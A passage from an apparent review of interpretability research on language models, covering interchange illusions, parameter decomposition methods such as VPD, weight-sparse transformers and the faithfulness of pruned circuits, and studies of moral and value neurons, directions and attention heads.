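Wu and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, disputed this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* They argued that explanations most people would accept can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the failures in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that the definition picks out only bad explanations, but the three-unit network still shows that a perfect interchange result can mislead. A sensible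 check is to patch a larger subspace that contains the direction. If the effect disappears, as it does in the toy network, the direction probably worked through a dormant route.

### When several explanations pass

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not have this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general assumptions, an arbitrary non-linear map can align any network with any algorithm. If every input gives a different activation vector, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Whenever the researcher changes a variable, the map can return a vector for which the network already gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the same name task using language models with random weights, which could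 not do the task.

A high score is therefore weak evidence about the network unless the map is simple. Requiring a linear map rules out the lookup table, but the researcher must then assume that the model encodes the variable linearly. The weekday circle meets that assumption because it lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control, since a similar score there would suggest that the result comes mostly from the map rather than from what the network learned.

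Even with restrictions, the explanation may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Some networks learned the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same answers through different intermediate variables. They found that several algorithms could pass the tests on the same network, and that one algorithm could match several different subspaces. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which intermediate step the model takes, though Méloux and colleagues suggest it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control the model.

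### From a direction back to the parts

A causal direction shows what a researcher can change to alter the model's behaviour, but many different mechanisms can produce the same direction. Because the residual stream is a sum, the strength of a feature along $d$ at a given layer is also a sum:

$$d \cdot h = d \cdot h_0 + \sum_c d \cdot o_c,$$

where $h_0$ is the original token vector and $o_c$ is what each earlier component $c$ has added. Suppose a theft feature has a strength of 10. One head might contribute 9 and ten neurons 0.1 each, or 100 neurons might contribute 0.1 each. Steering after these components have written to the stream has the same effect in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a nearly local mechanism from a widely distributed one.

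Computing the individual terms distinguishes them, but a component with a large term may only have copied the feature from another token position. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of such copying. They used only the weights to select the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that passed on J-lens directions most strongly and accurately. They then injected a concept into the model's activations and asked the model what it detected. Ablating the selected heads reduced how often the model reported the concept from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Ablating the selected heads changed the model's top prediction on ordinary text at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

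A small group of heads can therefore be important for moving features that are spread across many neurons. The experiment does not show which components compute those features, and Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space.

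## Splitting the weights, or training networks to be sparse

Finding the direction that represents a feature doesn't explain how the network computes that feature. The computation depends on the weights, so some researchers look for mechanisms in the weights instead of the activations. A group based mainly at Goodfire, an interpretability company, splits a trained network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Researchers at OpenAI instead train new networks in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

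### One mechanism in two heads and two layers

An invented network shows how a mechanism can cross the boundaries between components. Two attention heads each copy one number to the last token, and a later layer reads both numbers. The input has two features, theft and medicine, and there are no nonlinearities. The heads use the matrix $W_1$ and the later layer uses $W_2$:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

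$$W_2 = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one head. If a sentence mentions theft but not medicine, the input is (1, 0). The heads output (1, 1), and the later layer turns this back into (1, 0).

In each line, the first piece on the right handles theft and the second handles medicine. On the theft sentence, removing the medicine pieces, wholly or partly, does not change the output. Removing the first head gives (½, −½), which halves the theft signal and adds a false medicine signal. The theft mechanism therefore consists of one piece from each matrix and runs through both heads and both layers.

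One could also split $W_1$ by head, with one row in each piece. Those pieces would add up to $W_1$ too, but a sentence about theft alone would require both. Parameter decomposition looks for the split that uses the fewest pieces on each input.

### How the decomposition is trained

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), represented each mechanism as a full set of weights for the network, and these sets had to add up to the original weights. APD used gradients to estimate which sets mattered on each input, then penalised any change in the output when the network ran on those sets alone. A hundred mechanisms required about a hundred times the memory of the original model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called APD impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to training settings.

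Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of the simplest possible form:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$, like the pieces in the invented network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that operate on features in superposition. Researchers can later group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components.

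A helper network predicts the importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. If the importance is 0.2 and $r_c$ is 0.5, the strength is 0.6. Training penalises both changes in the output and high importance values, so the helper network learns to mark as few subcomponents as possible as important.

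The random strengths help expose effects that cancel. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to a logit and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that always removed them together could wrongly treat both as irrelevant. Keeping A at full strength and B at half strength raises the logit by 1.5, which shows that both matter.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made this test harder. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the values of $r_c$ that do the most damage, because random sampling may miss them. Its full training objective is

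$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes when the strengths are chosen adversarially or at random. The importance term penalises high values of $g_c$, and the remainder term penalises any gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

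The frequency term discourages a subcomponent from serving two unrelated functions. A subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens incurs a penalty proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This quantity is about 9,970 for one subcomponent that is fully important on 1,000 tokens, but it totals only about 8,970 for two subcomponents that are each fully important on a different 500 of them.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

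Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token.

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Training compute at which the original model had this loss |
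|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When only the subcomponents with any importance are kept, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training, so the 205 subcomponents are a rough account of what the model does at a token. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result of 10% on this measure for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, though the measure may not be comparable across models.

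The decomposition also fails when a search looks for harmful ablations. After 20 steps of search, the divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means no difference. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can change the predictions greatly. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a standard, because a search can exploit random interference in parts the model hardly uses, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

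VPD reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer active parts than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched. A clearer difference was that VPD did not split features when it had more capacity. VPD regularly used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents at every size tested, from half to four times the original number available, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly with dictionary size.

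The helper network requires a lot of compute for such a small language model. Based on the dimensions in the paper, its eight transformer layers contain about 400 million weights, six times as many as the whole language model. Bushnaq and colleagues want to scale the method up, and suggest that this will require better engineering and better ways to search for harmful ablations and predict importance.

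### Mechanisms that cross heads and layers

The clearest example of a shared mechanism is in the second layer, where VPD found a pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, that directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. A researcher studying one head at a time would probably call one of the layer's heads the previous-token head, because it attends to the previous token more than any other head does. But when Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent had very little effect.

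Other mechanisms in the same layer were concentrated in fewer heads. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" after "it" or "there" had most of its weight in two of the six heads. No query or key subcomponent was confined to one head, but VPD does not penalise spreading across heads, so this is weak evidence that the heads share a computation. The ablation of the previous-token mechanism is much stronger evidence.

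Mechanisms can also span layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents that were important on the same tokens, one group contained subcomponents from the attention blocks of two successive layers, all important mainly on opening angle brackets.

They traced a complete prediction in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". One pathway carried information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention block. Another detected the verb and promoted pronouns. Six subcomponents, almost all from these two pathways, seemed to be enough for the prediction, but a search that also included adversarial ablations kept 150.

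| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", all others removed | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents predict "her" better than the whole model does, which is itself a warning sign. They leave out the parts of the computation that promote other words and those that suppress them. This example is relevant to every circuit for which researchers replace everything outside it with a fixed value, including the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found for grammar. Those circuits also passed a test in which the circuit itself was removed, but not a test of adversarial combinations.

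Even the 150-piece graph does not specify the algorithm, because its edges are only gradient estimates for this one sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call their explanations incomplete.

The researchers also edited the weights by hand. They chose a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model completed emoticons with the open mouth of a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small update to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents. The experiment shows that a subcomponent can be specific enough to edit, but not that VPD is a better editing tool.

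### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025; ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to prevent tangled mechanisms from forming. Like Oskin, they trained new transformers that they hoped would be easier to read, but they used a standard design. They trained the models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited most activations so that about a quarter could be nonzero.

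A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. This constraint makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons or residual entries.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they attached an on-off switch to every neuron, attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value vector), and point where a block reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few parts on as possible. Switching a part off replaced its activation with its average over the training data. The search stopped at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

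At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with similar overall performance. Replacing the activations of the circuit's few parts with their averages, while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact, badly damaged its performance, so those parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output from that position, which the model uses to choose the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, which limits how much they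 can do that is unrelated to closing strings.

In another task, the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the model could mistake a long nested list for a flat one. For example, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model often failed on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close a flat list with two brackets.

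These predictions are stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because they are about how the unpruned model behaves on new inputs. However, the researchers examined only three circuits in depth, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. On more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

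For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Adding width while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, but the models still required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built for large blocks of numbers and handle scattered nonzero weights poorly. Gao and colleagues do not expect this kind of training to produce frontier models, and they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

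*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an interpretable role, and that the same was not true of dense models.

### Readable circuits that the model does not use

A small, readable circuit can still be an inaccurate account of the sparse model it came from. In February 2026, a researcher who replicated the OpenAI work trained sparse models on simple stories and searched for circuits in three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ended in a question mark. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks, but the result for question marks was mixed. The circuits looked interpretable, but four tests suggested that they were often unfaithful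 to the models.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There was no reason to expect the original model to do this, yet the search found a circuit that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. The search had evidently built a new behaviour by choosing which parts of the model to switch off.

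A second problem was that a pruned circuit moved information differently from the original model. In the original model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the original model finds the name.

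Pruning also changed what individual nodes represented. One node was active on male names in the original model, but in the pruned model it was active on female names, with the opposite sign. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Researchers who infer a node's role from the pruned model could therefore describe something the original model never does.

The last test concerned generalisation. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. The researcher pruned the model only on pairs of names with different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The original model usually gave the right answer even when both names had the same gender, with an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits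 had found the wrong rule and gave the right answer a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences.

The final layer normalisation may explain part of this, because it amplifies whatever remains after pruning, as it does when a head is ablated. Holding its scale at the original value produced much larger circuits but improved generalisation in only one of the two models tested.

The criticism applies more to the pruning method than to sparse training. It also does not directly refute the OpenAI circuits, because the replication zeroed the removed nodes instead of setting them to their average. Using averages usually produced larger circuits (around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun), which the researcher thought might have been more faithful.

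Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that irrelevant nodes can take any value they normally have without changing the result. They defended setting those nodes to their average values by arguing that moving a model away from its normal activations should harm performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for an arbitrary ablation, but the search tries many combinations and keeps those that help. The nonsense task and the six-piece circuit for "her" both show how misleading the result can be. The bracket circuit is better supported because predictions based on it held in the complete model.

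### Whether the mechanisms exist in ordinary models

Parameter decomposition is a more direct way to study dense models than sparse training, because it splits an existing dense model's weights into pieces that add up to the originals. If the previous-token mechanism is real, the original network uses it. But VPD may not have found the right pieces, since the model loses a lot of performance without the supposedly unimportant ones. The model is also tiny by current standards, and nobody yet knows whether the method would give equally readable pieces in a large one.

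The mechanism found in a sparse model may not be the one another network uses for the same task. Gao and colleagues found that largely the same tokens were hard for sparse and dense models. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. Both results are consistent with shared mechanisms, but different mechanisms can have the same weakness.

To connect sparse and dense models more closely, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. At each layer, one map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training runs part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other, and penalises any departure from the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then change one readable part of the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model.

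Gao and colleagues tested the bridge on two tasks with four-layer models. Changing the part that represents the type of quotation mark greatly raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with the other type. A similar change for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that researchers can use the bridge to find a direction that affects the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the feature through the same few connections as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would take less work than explaining a whole model.

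Compact circuits in sparse models are weak evidence that circuits in dense models are equally compact, because the sparse models' training was designed to produce them. The much larger circuits in comparable dense models suggest that they are not, although the pruning method may misjudge circuit size in both kinds of model. VPD provides evidence from a dense model, which is more relevant to the dispute over distributed features. In that model, at least one attention mechanism is spread across several heads, but its query and key parts can each be described by a single pair of directions.

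## Moral and value features as a test

Most of the mechanisms described so far handle grammar, facts, names or punctuation. Researchers have also reported neurons, attention heads, learned features and directions for moral judgement and values, and these claims are harder to check. A component that affects how the model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" may respond to moral content, to any judgement of good and bad, or just to the word "morally". Even if it responds to moral content, it may carry only a small part of the model's moral information.

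### Neurons selected for morality or values

Researchers usually look for moral neurons by comparing activations on contrasting texts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes several examples. Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) called a neuron moral if its activation differed between moral and immoral statements, and then ablated the neurons they found. Liga and Yu (2025) used pairs of prompts that ended in "is morally" and called for opposite verdicts. They picked the neurons whose activation at the last token differed most within the pairs, and used them to steer the model's verdict. Both groups used neutral text as a control. Dasdan and colleagues (2026) instead labelled neurons from automatically generated descriptions.

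Comparing moral text only with neutral text rules out neurons that respond to everything, but not neurons that respond to every kind of evaluation. A neuron that is active for theft, rudeness and shoddy work but not for plain descriptions would look like a moral neuron in this comparison.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, looked for neurons connected with broader values. They used the Schwartz Values Survey, which groups human values into four dimensions: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They gave a model a description of someone who holds a value, or of someone who holds the opposite, and told it to answer questions about everyday dilemmas from that point of view. For each neuron they then computed

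$$\delta = p^+ - p^-,$$

where $p^+$ is the share of prompts describing the value on which the neuron's activation, summed over all tokens, was above zero, and $p^-$ is the same share for the opposite value. They classed a neuron as supporting the value if $\delta$ was at least 3 percentage points, and as opposing it if $\delta$ was −3 points or lower. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer passed this test, and most of them were in the middle layers.

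To promote a value, Su and colleagues multiplied the activation of each supporting neuron by $1 + \delta\gamma$, usually with $\gamma = 2$, and set any positive activation of an opposing neuron to zero. A language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. The scores rose steadily as the group increased the number of selected neurons it edited from 10 to 50, while editing the same numbers of random neurons made little difference. Editing the full set in Llama 3.1 8B gave average scores of 4.08 to 4.68 across the four dimensions. The best of three other methods for choosing neurons reached 3.85 to 4.42.

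These neurons clearly influence the values the model expresses, but the experiment is weaker evidence that a few neurons contain those values. Suppose a neuron is positive on 60% of prompts that describe a value and 55% of prompts that describe its opposite. Its $\delta$ is 0.05, so it passes the test, although its activity hardly distinguishes the two. The edit also strengthens the neuron by only 10%. If many of the selected neurons are like this one, their combined effect looks more like that of a distributed code.

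The number of value neurons also depends on the threshold. Su and colleagues found that a lower threshold, which admits more neurons, produced higher value scores but worse writing, so they chose 3% as a compromise. Some neurons below that threshold must therefore matter too. Random neurons are a weak control, and neurons selected by the same procedure for another instruction, such as writing formally, would have better tested whether the effect is specific to values.

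### Directions for moral foundations

Other researchers look for directions, which does not require a threshold. Several use Moral Foundations Theory, an account from moral psychology that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each of the five original moral foundations by difference of means, comparing scenarios about that foundation with scenarios about the others or with breaches of social convention. Breaches of convention are a much stricter control than neutral text because people also disapprove of them. The group then compared the directions with human labels on Reddit posts and picked out the SAE features with the most similar directions.

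Yu and colleagues report that the models distinguish the foundations as human judgements do, and that steering with either the full directions or the SAE features shifts the models' moral answers predictably. They conclude that moral concepts are "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled". However, these directions, like any others, don't show how many components produce them.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined how such directions relate to each other. For each of six moral foundations, the study trained a linear probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic. The models were OLMo-2 1B and 7B and a mixture-of-experts model of similar design. The cosines between the six probe directions would be close to 1 if the models had only a general detector for moral content, and close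 to 0 if they represented the foundations separately.

The average cosine in the smaller OLMo-2 was 0.26. One can picture each direction $d_i$ as a common part $s$ plus a part $u_i$ of its own:

$$d_i = \sqrt{c}\; s + \sqrt{1-c}\; u_i.$$

If $s$ and all the $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the cosine between any two directions is $c$. With $c = 0.26$, the common part accounts for about a quarter of each direction's squared length, and the rest is specific to its foundation.

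Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, sentiment and grammatical number. The average cosine between these probes was 0.013. But when non-moral concepts were all contrasted with one shared pool of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53, twice that of the moral probes, because the same neutral average was subtracted in every direction. If the averages for the concepts and the neutral pool were unrelated vectors of equal length, this subtraction alone would produce a cosine of 0.5. A study that used a shared pool could therefore find a common "moral" direction that came entirely from its controls.

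The matched sentences avoid this artefact, but the common part may still not be specifically moral. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run a control with emotional but non-moral sentences. The six non-moral concepts also have little in common, so one would expect their average cosine to be low. Six kinds of emotion, or six kinds of practical mistake, would be a closer comparison.

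The directions also depended heavily on the texts used to find them. In the larger OLMo-2, each foundation's direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction computed for the same foundation from an independent set of moral scenarios. Two random directions in that model would typically have a cosine below 0.02, so the two sets agree more than chance. The agreement is still too weak to treat either direction as the model's complete representation of a foundation such as fairness or care.

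Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The plane spanned by the two foundations' directions accounted for about 12% of the dilemma direction's squared length, compared with about 4% for planes spanned by two unrelated foundations. The remaining 88% may partly represent the conflict itself, but it may also reflect writing style, because the dilemmas were short narratives and the single-foundation sentences were plain statements. Adding a model's directions for theft and care would therefore probably not reproduce its representation of stealing medicine for a child.

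### Three explanations for a "moral" head

These studies don't show whether a component that changes a moral verdict is specific to morality. Liga and colleagues designed their experiment to test this for attention heads by comparing three explanations with different predictions.

| What the heads respond to | When the prompt contains "morally" | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | They matter more for moral pairs than for other norms | They matter more for moral pairs than for other norms |
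| Judgement by any norm | They matter equally for moral pairs and other norms | They matter equally for moral pairs and other norms |
| The word "morally" | They matter whatever the phrase is about | They no longer matter much |

To test these predictions, the group wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in one to three tokens. In moral pairs, the difference concerned harm, fairness, honesty or a similar standard, as in comforting or mocking a crying child. In what they called normative pairs, it concerned prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, as in greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Descriptive pairs involved no judgment of anyone's conduct, as in the harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

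Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category the writers had intended. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four annotators agreed with the intended better version and at least four recognised the intended kind of standard. The median moral rating also had to be high for moral pairs and low for the others. This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative pairs.

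Liga and colleagues gave 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each phrase followed by either "is morally" or "is". Two fixed sentences at the start of the prompt called a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, which encouraged the models to continue with an evaluative word. The score $S$ was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative words, such as "wrong". A model's preference on each pair was the difference in $S$ between the better and worse versions.

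### Why raw effects mislead

To measure the effect of a head $h$ on a pair $i$, Liga and colleagues ran the worse version with the output of that head copied from the better version:

$$e_{ih} = S_i(\text{worse};\ \text{do}(h = h(\text{better}))) - S_i(\text{worse}).$$

This is ordinary activation patching. They then divided the size of each effect by the total over all heads in the model:

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}.$$

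An invented model with four heads shows why the division matters.

| Head | Effect on moral pair | Effect on control pair | Ratio of effects | Share on moral pair | Share on control pair | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 20% | 30% | 0.7 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 15% | 25% | 0.6 |
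| Total | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | |

All four heads have larger effects on the moral pair, so a researcher who compared raw effects might call all of them moral. But the total effect is twice as large on the moral pair, perhaps only because the model's answer changes more easily there. As a share of the total, only head A's effect is larger on the moral pair, and by a factor of 2 instead of 4. But shares must add up to 100%, so a larger share for A leaves less for the other heads. The low ratios for C and D therefore don't show that those heads work against moral content.

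The same problem appeared in real models. Liga and colleagues first searched for moral heads with an older set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on the moral pairs, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large as on the controls. When the group replaced the controls with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03. The earlier gap therefore came from other differences between the moral pairs and the descriptive controls, not from moral content. The descriptive controls had different endings, answer words and subjects, such as the weather in Paris.

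Choosing heads and testing them on the same pairs also exaggerates how specific they are, because some heads rank highly on any set by chance. Even on new pairs, heads chosen for their large shares of the effect on moral pairs may favour moral pairs slightly, since the effect is divided among heads somewhat differently in any two sets. To correct for this, Liga and colleagues also chose heads in the same way on normative pairs and checked whether those heads favoured normative pairs as much as the first group favoured moral pairs.

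### The same heads for theft and bad manners

For the main test, the group took the ten heads in each model that had seemed most moral in the original search. They divided the heads' average share on the new moral pairs by their average share on the new normative pairs, then took the geometric mean of this ratio over the 14 models. A ratio of 1 means the heads matter equally for both kinds of pairs. Before running any model on the new pairs, the group decided to treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as showing no meaningful preference.

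The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads that seemed moral in the search were therefore no more important for moral judgements than for judgements about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. They did not depend on the word "morally" either, because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

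Different ways of choosing the heads gave similar results. Liga and colleagues chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The moral-to-normative ratio was 1.04 with "morally" and 0.99 without it. Heads chosen using half of the normative pairs favoured other normative pairs by factors of 1.01 and 1.12. The heads showed a slight moral preference (a ratio of 1.12) when the two opening sentences were missing and the phrase ended in "is morally". Replacing "morally" with "socially" gave 1.08, so most of that preference did not depend on a moral word.

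The ten heads seem to take part in evaluation in general, not just in judging conduct, so even "normative" may be too narrow a label. Their share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, but the descriptive pairs were all about things. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 58 more in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on normative pairs, which suggests that they take part somewhat more when the phrase is about a person.

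### What ten heads account for

Patching shows what a head adds to the difference between two phrases, but the model might reach the same preference without that head. Liga and colleagues therefore replaced the outputs of all ten heads with their averages and measured how much of the preference disappeared. The table gives medians over the 14 models. Small differences between rows mean little, because the bare phrase and the choice between options were scored differently, and the ETHICS row compares the averages of two groups of scenarios instead of paired phrases.

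| Prompt | Lost on moral pairs | Lost on normative pairs | Lost without ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences, ending in "is morally" | 23% | 28% | about 1% |
| Opening sentences, ending in "is" | 18% | 21% | about 1% |
| The phrase and "is", nothing else | 24% | 22% | 3% |
| A choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% | 5% to 7% |
| Scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark | 37% to 39% | not applicable | 1% to 3% |

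The last row is important because the group did not write its sentences. They come from ETHICS, an established set of short first-person scenarios that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Without the ten heads, the gap between the average scores of 200 acceptable and 200 unacceptable scenarios shrank by more than a third, but the models still ranked the scenarios almost as well. In one version of the prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%. The benchmark also cannot be used to test whether the heads are specific to morality, because every scenario in it involves a moral judgement.

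In Llama 3.2 1B, removing ten heads, about 2% of the total, took away around a fifth of the preference, which is a large effect for so few parts but far from the whole mechanism. On moral pairs ending in "morally", removing only the top head took away about 2% of the preference, and removing the top five took away about 10%. The ten heads with the largest shares, which overlap only partly with the ten that had seemed most moral, accounted for 41%, leaving more than half unexplained. Later components may compensate for a removal, so these figures could understate how much the heads normally contribute.

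The heads also affect the answer mostly through other components. They directly contributed a median of 2.2% of the difference between positive and negative answer words with "morally" and 1.4% without. All attention heads together directly contributed about 30%, and the MLP blocks contributed nearly three quarters. Edge attribution suggested that the strongest input to the ten heads also usually came from MLP blocks. The ten heads are therefore in the middle of a longer pathway, and many of the components before and after them are neurons that the experiment did not identify individually.

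Two findings call for caution about the removal results. In Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, removing some random sets of ten heads destroyed the preference almost completely. And when the models chose between two labelled options, the ten heads mattered more than any of 20 random sets in only six models for moral pairs and seven for normative pairs. These heads may partly prepare an evaluative word, which a choice between A and B doesn't require.

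### Where models represent the kind of norm

The models can distinguish moral norms from other norms when asked, even though they treat them alike. Given a few examples and a phrase ending in "is a matter of", each model completed the phrase with the standard the annotators had chosen 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards. Liga and colleagues then looked for this information using prompts that did not ask about it.

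A linear classifier trained on what the ten heads add to the residual stream identified the kind of norm with 83% accuracy. A classifier trained on the output of ten random heads was equally accurate. Information about the kind of norm can therefore be read from many heads, so finding it in one head is no reason to think that head is special.

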